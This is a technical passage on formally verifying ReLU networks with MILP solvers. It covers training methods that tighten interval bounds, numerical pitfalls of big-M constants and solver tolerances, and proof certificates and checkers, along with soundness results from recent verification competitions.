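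The **gap penalty** directly measures how loose the LP relaxation is. With the input fixed at a training example, an LP minimises the network's output over the relaxation. The penalty is the true output minus this minimum. Suppose the small network's output is −h1 − h2. At x1 = x2 = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows h1 = h2 = 1 and an output of −2, so the gap is 2.

Tsay differentiates the gap using the LP's dual variables, which solvers return anyway and which measure how the optimum responds to a change in each constraint. With the big-M constants held fixed, the derivative of the LP's minimum with respect to a bias is the dual variable of that neuron's equation. For a weight, the derivative is this dual variable times the LP's value for the input that the weight multiplies. Holding the constants fixed leaves out how the weights affect the bounds, but adding the width penalty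 roughly makes up for this.

The experiments test optimisation rather than verification. Each network approximates a known function, and Gurobi minimises the network's output over the whole input domain, with big-M constants from interval arithmetic and a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The MILP has the same form as in verification, but the input region is much larger than in a robustness check. One interval pass per training step is enough here because the region never changes. Training for robustness would need a pass for the box around each training image.

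The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons that approximate Ackley's function, a standard test function with many local minima. The errors are relative to training without a penalty and are averages over this function and two easier ones.

| Penalty | λ | Relative test error | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 125.0 | 777.85 | Over 1,800 s |
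| Width | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 99.3 | 8.54 | 470 s |
| Stability | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 101.2 | 12.68 | 492 s |
| Gap | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Width and gap | 0.0001 | 0.89 | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2.5 s |
| Width | 0.001 | 1.75 | 66.5 | 1.78 | 2.5 s |
| Stability | 0.001 | 1.34 | 83.3 | 3.54 | 36 s |
| Gap | 0.001 | 2.17 | 125.0 | 0.00 | 74 s |
| Width and gap | 0.001 | 3.75 | 64.2 | 0.00 | 0.2 s |

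The gap penalty nearly closes the relaxation gap but leaves every neuron unstable, so Gurobi still has many binary variables to branch on. The width penalty makes about a fifth of the neurons stable at the lower strength but leaves a larger gap. Using both penalties cuts the solve time to 2.5 seconds, whereas using either alone leaves it at 470 seconds or more.

Tsay reports a speed-up of up to four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to rows like the last one, where the solve time falls from over 1,800 seconds to 0.2 but the networks' error is almost four times the baseline. At the lower penalty strength, the error is no worse than without a penalty, and solving is still at least 700 times faster. On a five-input version of the function, the weak combined penalty cut the solve time for networks with 250 neurons from over 1,800 seconds to 0.52.

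The gap penalty also lengthens training, because it requires solving LPs throughout. Training one of the five-layer networks took about 108 seconds without a penalty, 264 with the weak width penalty and 1,106 with the weak combination. On Ackley's function, the combination's faster solves make up for the 842 seconds it adds over the weak width penalty by the second solve. If a higher error is acceptable, the stronger width penalty is an alternative that took only about 183 seconds to train and also gave a solve time of 2.5 seconds.

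Accuracy doesn't always fall. In a second set of experiments, the networks predicted the cost of serving customers from a chosen set of facilities. With a width penalty of λ = 0.01, the five-layer networks had 19 unstable neurons on average instead of 125, and the solve time fell from 702 seconds to 0.19. The prediction loss also fell, from 3.06 to 2.86. A weak L1 penalty did nearly as well, with a solve time of 0.61 seconds and a loss of 2.87, although it left 104 neurons unstable.

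### Penalising and removing weights

An L1 penalty narrows the intervals by reducing the sum of absolute weights. It needs no interval pass, and common training libraries support it. Plate and colleagues measured its effect on networks with up to ten hidden layers. With λ = 0.00001, the average width of the bounds fell to 5% of its original value, and the share of stable neurons rose by 12 percentage points. Gurobi solved 352 of 360 problems, compared with 151 without the penalty. On problems it could solve both with and without the penalty, it took 11% of the original time. Large penalties made the predictions worse, especially for Ackley's function, but moderate ones sometimes improved them.

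These results raise a doubt about Tsay's comparison with L1 on the test functions. His weakest L1 penalty, λ = 0.0001, multiplied the error of the five-layer networks by 33. Plate and colleagues got large speed-ups with penalties as small as a thousandth of that. The width penalty might still outperform a well-tuned L1 penalty, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

Some training methods widen the bounds instead. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. In Plate and colleagues' tests, a dropout rate of 10% made the bounds about 13 times as wide, reduced the share of stable neurons by 20 percentage points and made solving take almost six times as long.

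Sparsification sets small weights to exactly zero after training. Tjeng and colleagues sparsified their digit classifier, which had one layer of 500 neurons. As they removed more weights, the test error rose slightly, but the solver timed out on fewer images, so the proven upper limit on the error under attack fell. Interval bounds are exact in that network, so the gain can't have come from tightening them. Removing weights can narrow the neurons' true ranges and make the LPs sparser.

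Pruning goes further by alternately removing weights and retraining. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares three versions on networks with roughly 10,000 to 200,000 parameters. Weight pruning removes the smallest weights, and node pruning removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. The third version trains with a penalty that drives all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, then applies node pruning.

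In the deepest network, which had 20 layers of 102 neurons, interval bounds were about 10¹⁰ wide on average before pruning. The third version reduced bound widths by up to ten orders of magnitude when it removed 60% of the neurons. At that level, the largest networks could also be solved within two hours, while ordinary node pruning had to remove 80% of the neurons to achieve this and weight pruning 99% of the weights. Overall, pruning made the solves between ten and ten thousand times faster. Because it reduces the number of variables and the number of binary variables as well as the bound widths, the speedup can't be attributed to tighter bounds alone.

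How much accuracy pruning loses depends on the size and shape of the network. Large networks lost little, but pruning 99% of the weights from the smallest deep, narrow network raised its average percentage error by up to 70 points. For someone who needs only one solve, pruning can also take more time than it saves.

The paper also states a proposition that removing weights never widens an interval in the network if the other weights stay the same. This is true of a pre-activation whose inputs keep their bounds, but it can fail in later layers. Suppose a neuron computes h1 − 10h2, with h1 in [0, 1] and h2 in [1, 1.1]. Its interval is [−11, −9], so it always outputs 0. Without the weight of −10, its interval is [0, 1]. This interval is narrower, but the output now varies between 0 and 1, which widens the intervals in the next layer. In the paper's measurements, average widths still fall steadily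 as more weights are pruned, even after retraining, so such cases seem to have little effect on the average. A verifier must still recompute the bounds after pruning.

### Reducing the number of regions after training

Region reduction, the bias-shifting and merging method from *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, changes a trained network without retraining it. It runs sample inputs through the network and finds neurons with the same state on at least 90% of them. If shifting such a neuron's bias by at most 30% of the neuron's observed range would make its state the same on every sample, the method makes the shift and adjusts the next layer's biases to offset the average error. LP bounds identify the neurons that are inactive from the start.

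The table compares it with other methods on a model of biomass gasification with eight hidden layers of 30 neurons. Each row covers five networks, and each solve had a two-hour limit. The times are averages and include any work done after the original training.

| Network | Mean absolute error | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0011 | 0 of 5 | 7,200 s |
| Region-reduced | 0.0022 | 5 of 5 | 154 s |
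| 20% of neurons pruned, briefly retrained | 0.0060 | 5 of 5 | 3,602 s |
| Smaller network trained to imitate the original | 0.0029 | 3 of 5 | 21,305 s |
| Original architecture trained with an L1 penalty | 0.0012 | 5 of 5 | 19 s |

For a network trained without a penalty, region reduction was by far the best method to apply after training. Training with an L1 penalty worked better still, with a faster MILP solve and about half the error. Applying region reduction to the L1-trained networks hardly changed the total time.

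For neurons that the method makes active on all samples, the paper fixes the binary variable at 1 and keeps the other big-M constraints. A verifier would need to treat these neurons differently, because the constraints then require the pre-activation to be at least 0. They exclude any input outside the samples that makes it negative, and that input could be a counterexample. A sound alternative is to remove the ReLU and encode the neuron as y = a, as long as the deployed network also omits the ReLU.

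### Rescaling neurons

Plate and colleagues also reduce the big-M constants without changing the function the network computes. They multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor s and divide its outgoing weights by s. Since ReLU(sa) = s·ReLU(a), the neuron's output is multiplied by s, and the smaller or larger outgoing weights cancel this change. They choose the factors that minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases, which is a convex optimisation problem in the logarithms of the factors.

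In the small network, scaling the first neuron by ½ changes its pre-activation to (x1 + x2)/2, which has the interval [−1, 1], and its outgoing weights to 2. This halves its big-M constants, but its contribution to the next layer still lies in [0, 2].

A change of variables shows that the MILP has become no easier. Let a' = sa and y' = sy, and keep the binary variable δ the same. The rescaled neuron's interval bounds are sl and su, so its constraints are:

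y' ≥ 0

y' ≥ a'

y' ≤ suδ

y' ≤ a' − sl(1 − δ)

Substituting for a' and y' and dividing by s gives the original four inequalities. Every solution of one LP relaxation therefore corresponds to a solution of the other with the same input, binary values and network output. The two relaxations have the same optimum, both at the start and after any branching. The set of stable neurons is also the same, since sl < 0 < su exactly when l < 0 < u. Bounds computed with LPs scale the same way, so LP tightening finds no more stable neurons after rescaling.

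This holds in exact arithmetic, but real solvers use rounding and numerical tolerances, so smaller constants could still affect their speed. In Plate and colleagues' tests, rescaling alone left the share of stable neurons unchanged, cut computing time by 6% and raised the number of solved problems from 303 to 307 out of 360.

Rescaling followed by LP tightening cut the time to 0.47 of the original, and LP tightening alone cut it to 0.57. This difference doesn't show that rescaling helps, because the 0.57 includes the networks with clipped ReLUs, while the 0.47 covers only the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs. The combination also solved 299 problems, slightly fewer than the 303 solved with the original networks.

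By the same argument, training could in principle lower a penalty based on the size of the bounds without making verification any easier. Multiplying the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases by 0.1, and the last layer's weights by 10, leaves the network's function and the difficulty of the MILP unchanged. But every hidden interval becomes a tenth as wide, so Tsay's width and stability penalties both fall by 90%. Training evidently did more than rescale the network in Tsay's experiments, because the number of unstable neurons and the relaxation gap at the output both fell, and rescaling can't change either. These two quantities are therefore a better check on such training than the average width.

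### Networks trained for certified robustness

Interval-based certified training applies the interval rule to the whole network. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on the scores over the box of allowed changes. It then trains the network on the worst combination, with the correct label at its lower bound and the other labels at their upper bounds. If the correct label still has the highest score in this combination, the interval bounds prove that the image is robust, and the exact verifier isn't needed. Attacks can settle some of the remaining images, and only the rest need an exact search.

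This training targets the output bounds, whereas Tsay's penalties act on every hidden neuron. The hidden intervals usually shrink as well, because wide ones make the output bounds loose. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* notes that networks trained for certified robustness tend to have fewer unstable neurons.

Tjeng and colleagues verified their certified digit classifier much faster than its adversarially trained counterpart, but it had been trained with linear bounds, and the verifier used LPs as well as intervals. We therefore can't tell from the timings how many images interval arithmetic alone would have verified, or whether training with intervals would have made verification as fast.

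Requiring interval bounds to prove everything heavily restricts the weights and can greatly reduce accuracy. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* instead trains the network against attacks, adds an interval-based penalty that keeps the relaxation close to the network, and uses branch and bound for the proofs. For small perturbations of colour images, this gave a better balance between accuracy and proven robustness than earlier methods. If a strong verifier is available, training only has to make the network easy enough for that verifier, so a weaker penalty can be enough.

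### When the network can't change

All the methods with large speed-ups produce a different network, which its owner has to test again and deploy in place of the original for the proofs to apply. Plate and colleagues point out that retraining is not always feasible, for example when the network was built for simulation. A verifier that receives a fixed network, as in the verification competition, can't use these methods. It can still use exact compression and rescaling, which preserve the network's function, but otherwise it has to tighten the bounds or search.

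If retraining is possible, a mild L1 penalty is a sensible first step because it adds little to the training time and has often been enough. If many neurons are still unstable, the width penalty is worth trying. The gap penalty makes training longer, so it is worth trying when there will be enough verification queries to save more time than the training adds.

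## Checking that the bounds are valid and the verdict can be trusted

Fang and Serra warn modellers against big-M constants that are too small or too large. If the constant is too small, the MILP excludes inputs that belong to the region, and the verifier may report a false claim as proven. If it is too large, the MILP is still correct in exact arithmetic, but solvers round numbers and tolerate small constraint violations, and a large constant magnifies the resulting errors.

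### Constants that are too small

Suppose a verifier computes first-layer bounds for the small network with both inputs in [−0.4, 0.4]. The pre-activations x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then lie in [−0.8, 0.8]. If the verifier uses these bounds on the full square, the MILP includes only inputs that keep both pre-activations in that range. These inputs form a diamond that covers 32% of the square. Inside it, h1 + h2 is at most 1.6, so the verifier wrongly concludes that the sum stays below 1.8 on the whole square, when it is 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

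Tjeng and colleagues have the solver search the region for an input that gets a wrong label, and they count the image as robust if no such input exists. Invalid bounds can make the MILP exclude the counterexample, or even every input, and the solver then returns the same result as for a correct proof. One quick test is to drop the wrong-label requirement and fix the input to the unperturbed image. The solver must then find a solution, and the output values in that solution must match the network's.

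Invalid bounds cause a different error when they make an unstable neuron look stable. Bounds computed for inputs in [−0.4, 0.4] give a neuron with pre-activation h1 + h2 − 1.7 the interval [−1.7, −0.1], so the verifier replaces its output with 0. On the full square, the neuron can output 0.3. The equation y = 0 keeps the inputs that activate the neuron but gives them the wrong output, which can lead to false counterexamples as well as false proofs.

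### Constants that are too large

A solver accepts a binary variable that is only approximately 0 or 1. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default integrality tolerance of 0.00001, so δ = 0.00001 counts as 0. Suppose a neuron has constants u = 1,000,000 and l = −1,000,000 and a pre-activation of −5. Its output should be 0, but the constraint y ≤ uδ allows an output of up to 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, and the other constraints don't prevent this. Similarly, δ = 0.99999 counts as 1, which allows an active neuron's output to exceed its pre-activation by up to 10.

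The possible error is the constant times the tolerance. The smallest tolerance that Gurobi accepts is 10⁻⁹.

| Constant u | False output at the default tolerance | False output at the smallest tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 10 |

The case in the last row is plausible, since interval bounds in the 20-layer network from the pruning study were about 10¹⁰ wide before pruning. Tighter bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed.

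Rescaling the neurons doesn't help here. It shrinks a neuron's false output along with its big-M constant, but the larger outgoing weights pass the same error to the next layer.

A smaller tolerance has its own risks. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very tight values may significantly increase the running time. *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, from the modelling software company AIMMS, adds that too small a value may lead Gurobi to conclude falsely that a problem has no solution. A verifier that treats "no solution" as a proof would then report a false one. CPLEX accepts a tolerance of zero, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* notes that rounding may still leave small deviations. Indicator constraints are another option, and Gurobi says they may give more accurate solutions but often take more processing time.

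Badly scaled numbers can also make a solver fail outright. In an example from the same documentation, Gurobi solves an LP and then mathematically equivalent versions of it, whose columns have been multiplied by random factors. With factors of up to 10⁸, the solver stops almost at once and reports the problem as infeasible or unbounded. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude.

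Even with small constants, a verdict can be unreliable if the minimum output is very close to zero. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001. Different algorithms, or the same one with and without presolve, can then give different answers about whether a borderline problem has a solution. A verifier can guard against this by requiring the proven minimum to exceed a small positive margin instead of zero.

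### Where invalid bounds come from

The diamond example shows what happens when a program reuses bounds outside the region it computed them for. This can easily happen if the program stores the bounds for one image and loads them for the next. Often the next image violates the stored bounds, so the test with the fixed input fails. If the two regions overlap, the next image may pass the test while points near the edge of its region still violate the bounds.

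Mismatched input normalisation is harder to notice. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, pixel values from 0 to 1 become values from −2 to 2, and a change of 0.1 becomes 0.4. If the verifier allows a change of 0.1 after normalisation, it checks a quarter of the intended range for each pixel. The bounds and the MILP agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. An attack on the original pixels might reveal it by finding a counterexample for an image that the verifier certified as robust.

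Bounds from an unfinished LP or MILP are invalid if the verifier reads the best value found so far instead of the proven bound. Proven bounds can only tighten with more solving time, so if a longer time limit widens a neuron's bounds, the verifier is reading the wrong value.

SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, takes this risk with a network's outputs. It estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proven if no value in that range violates it. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues list 204 such proofs in the main track and two incorrect results.

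Single-precision arithmetic causes smaller errors. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can move a bound by up to 0.00006. That is 60 times the violation Gurobi allows by default, and the errors add up over a long sum. This can happen when a verifier computes bounds in single precision on a graphics processor and passes them to a double-precision solver. α,β-CROWN, for example, can run in either precision. Typical signs are pre-activations that cross their bounds by tiny amounts and verdicts that change when the verifier recomputes the bounds in double precision.

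### Rounding the intervals outward

Rounding errors have led exact verifiers to accept false claims, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) documents. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between verifiers that are sound in theory and their floating-point implementations.

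For interval arithmetic, the remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and multiplies 1.24 by 1.13 to get an upper bound. The exact product is 1.4012. Rounding to the nearest number gives 1.40, which is too low to be a valid upper bound, while rounding up gives 1.41. If the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up in every multiplication and addition, the final interval contains the exact one.

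Ordinary machine-learning libraries don't offer this kind of rounding for matrix products, but a program can compute the bounds normally and then widen them to cover the rounding error. If a neuron adds up n products, that error is at most about n·r times the sum of their absolute values, where r is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. This limit holds whatever order the hardware adds the products in.

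For the 784-pixel neuron from earlier, whose absolute weights add up to 15.68, the margin is about 0.0007 in single precision and 10⁻¹² in double precision. Either margin hardly loosens an interval with a half-width of 1.57.

Developers of competition tools seldom promise this level of care. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they don't make that claim for runs on a GPU.

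### Safe bounds from approximate LP solutions

An LP solver also rounds, so the optimum it reports may lie slightly on the wrong side of the true one. Neumaier and Shcherbina published a remedy in 2004 that uses the LP's dual variables, which are multipliers for the constraints. As in β-CROWN, any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver's approximate ones are good enough.

In the small network, the LP's upper bound of 3 on h1 + h2 comes from adding the two upper lines, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, with multipliers of exactly 1. Suppose the solver instead returns 0.999 and 1.001. Multiplying the lines by these numbers and collecting the remaining terms gives

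h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + x1 − 0.001·x2 + 0.001·h1 − 0.001·h2

The interval rule finds the largest value of the right-hand side, using x1 = 1, x2 = −1, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The result is 3.003, which is slightly loose but valid. If the program also rounds this last calculation upward, the bound no longer depends on the solver's accuracy.

The method needs finite bounds on every variable, and interval arithmetic can supply them, but very loose intervals can make the final bound too weak to be useful. For example, a leftover term with a coefficient of 10⁻⁹ can weaken the bound by up to 10 if its variable has an interval 10¹⁰ wide.

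The same idea works for a whole search. For every case the verifier discards, it can save the multipliers that justify discarding it. Some prove a lower bound on the output, and others prove that the case contains no inputs. For the empty case in the β-CROWN example, a checker needs only the multipliers ½, ½ and 1 to confirm that the three constraints contradict each other.

Two papers from 2025 build verifiers around such certificates. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* stores the multipliers as fractions and checks them in exact arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the solver. It also produces certificates for bound propagation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that the time to check a certificate grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions.

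### Running the network as a check

A reported counterexample is easy to check: the verifier confirms that the input lies in the region, runs it through the original network, and confirms that the output violates the property. This exposes false counterexamples caused by oversized constants or by neurons that the verifier wrongly treated as stable.

The competition changed its version of this check in 2026. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the specification slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers correct, because a property may hold on the stated region but fail on a slightly larger one. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that reported a proof.

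A verifier can also check its bounds by running the network on inputs sampled from the region and comparing every pre-activation with the neuron's bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves that they are invalid. The competition tool ACT includes such a check.

Random samples are a weak test, however, because they rarely come close to a neuron's extremes. If every weight in the earlier 784-pixel neuron is 0.02 or −0.02, and each pixel can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the pre-activation can move by up to 1.57 from its central value. For random inputs, its standard deviation is only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. A bound that allows a movement of 0.157, a tenth of the true range, would still be almost five standard deviations from the center, so thousands of random samples would probably miss the error.

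A better test for first-layer neurons is to use the signs of the weights to find the corner of the box where the pre-activation is largest, and test the bound there. For deeper neurons, the verifier can search for extreme values by gradient ascent, as an attack does for the output. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the bounds are valid.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Running the network can't confirm a proof. In the competition, a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, an architecture for images, and no participant could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while no other tool reported more than 123. We can't tell from the competition results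 whether this is a real advance or another undetected error.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this problem with networks that have known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere, and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Any claimed proof for an instance with a known counterexample must be false, and the benchmark has 206 such hidden counterexamples across 26 networks.

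Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two did so because their bounds were invalid. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that average-pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and silently computed wrong bounds when they did. (Its developers have since fixed the bug.) Agreement between two verifiers therefore adds little assurance if they share the code that computes their bounds.

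None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is reassuring for the most common cases, but the networks' inputs had at most 75 values, and the verifiers often failed to reach a verdict.

The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 every instance had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version mixes instances with and without hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, received one penalty on the 60 instances, and NeuralSAT received eight. Another benchmark converts logic puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks. These networks have only one hidden layer, where interval bounds are exact, so they test the rest of the verifier more than its bounds.

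In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that outputs them. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58, mostly on a benchmark whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so a small network does not guarantee a correct verdict.

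Vibecheck, which came second overall, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its record is encouraging, but it mainly shows that no other tool refuted its proofs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its whole proof for an independent program to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for Marabou. The proof is a tree with a branch for each case of the search. At the end of each branch, the checker uses the saved multipliers to combine the constraints and confirm that they contradict each other. If a rounding error led to a false proof, this check fails and the user gets a warning.

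This checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it still has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents an alternative written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proves the implementation correct, including the mathematical results it relies on.

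The proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac et al., 2025) removes facts that the verifier learned during the search but didn't need for the proof. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a work in progress, aims for shorter proofs by splitting each into two parts, one proving the property for a simplified network and the other proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

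If the checker accepts the verifier's neuron bounds without checking them, it will also accept a proof based on invalid bounds. Interval arithmetic helps because the checker can recompute interval bounds from the input box, using exact fractions or outward rounding, and then use them to check tighter bounds from LPs. A proof of this kind can still pass when the input region is wrong or normalisation is missing, so someone has to compare the problem statement with the system in use.

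Most competition results come without such proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof usually applies to an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after each operation, and its result can depend on the hardware and the order of additions. If the proven margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error in the output, the verdict also holds for the deployed network; otherwise, it may not.

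*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives conditions under which a robustness certificate from real arithmetic still holds when the network runs in floating point. The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic is larger at 16 bits, which has fewer digits but is commonly used to make networks run faster.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 problems, 76 of them with a proof, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC settled more but reported 121 false violations, and PeSCo gave 10 false proofs. For most networks, it is more practical for now to verify the ideal network with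 a margin that covers the deployed network's rounding errors.
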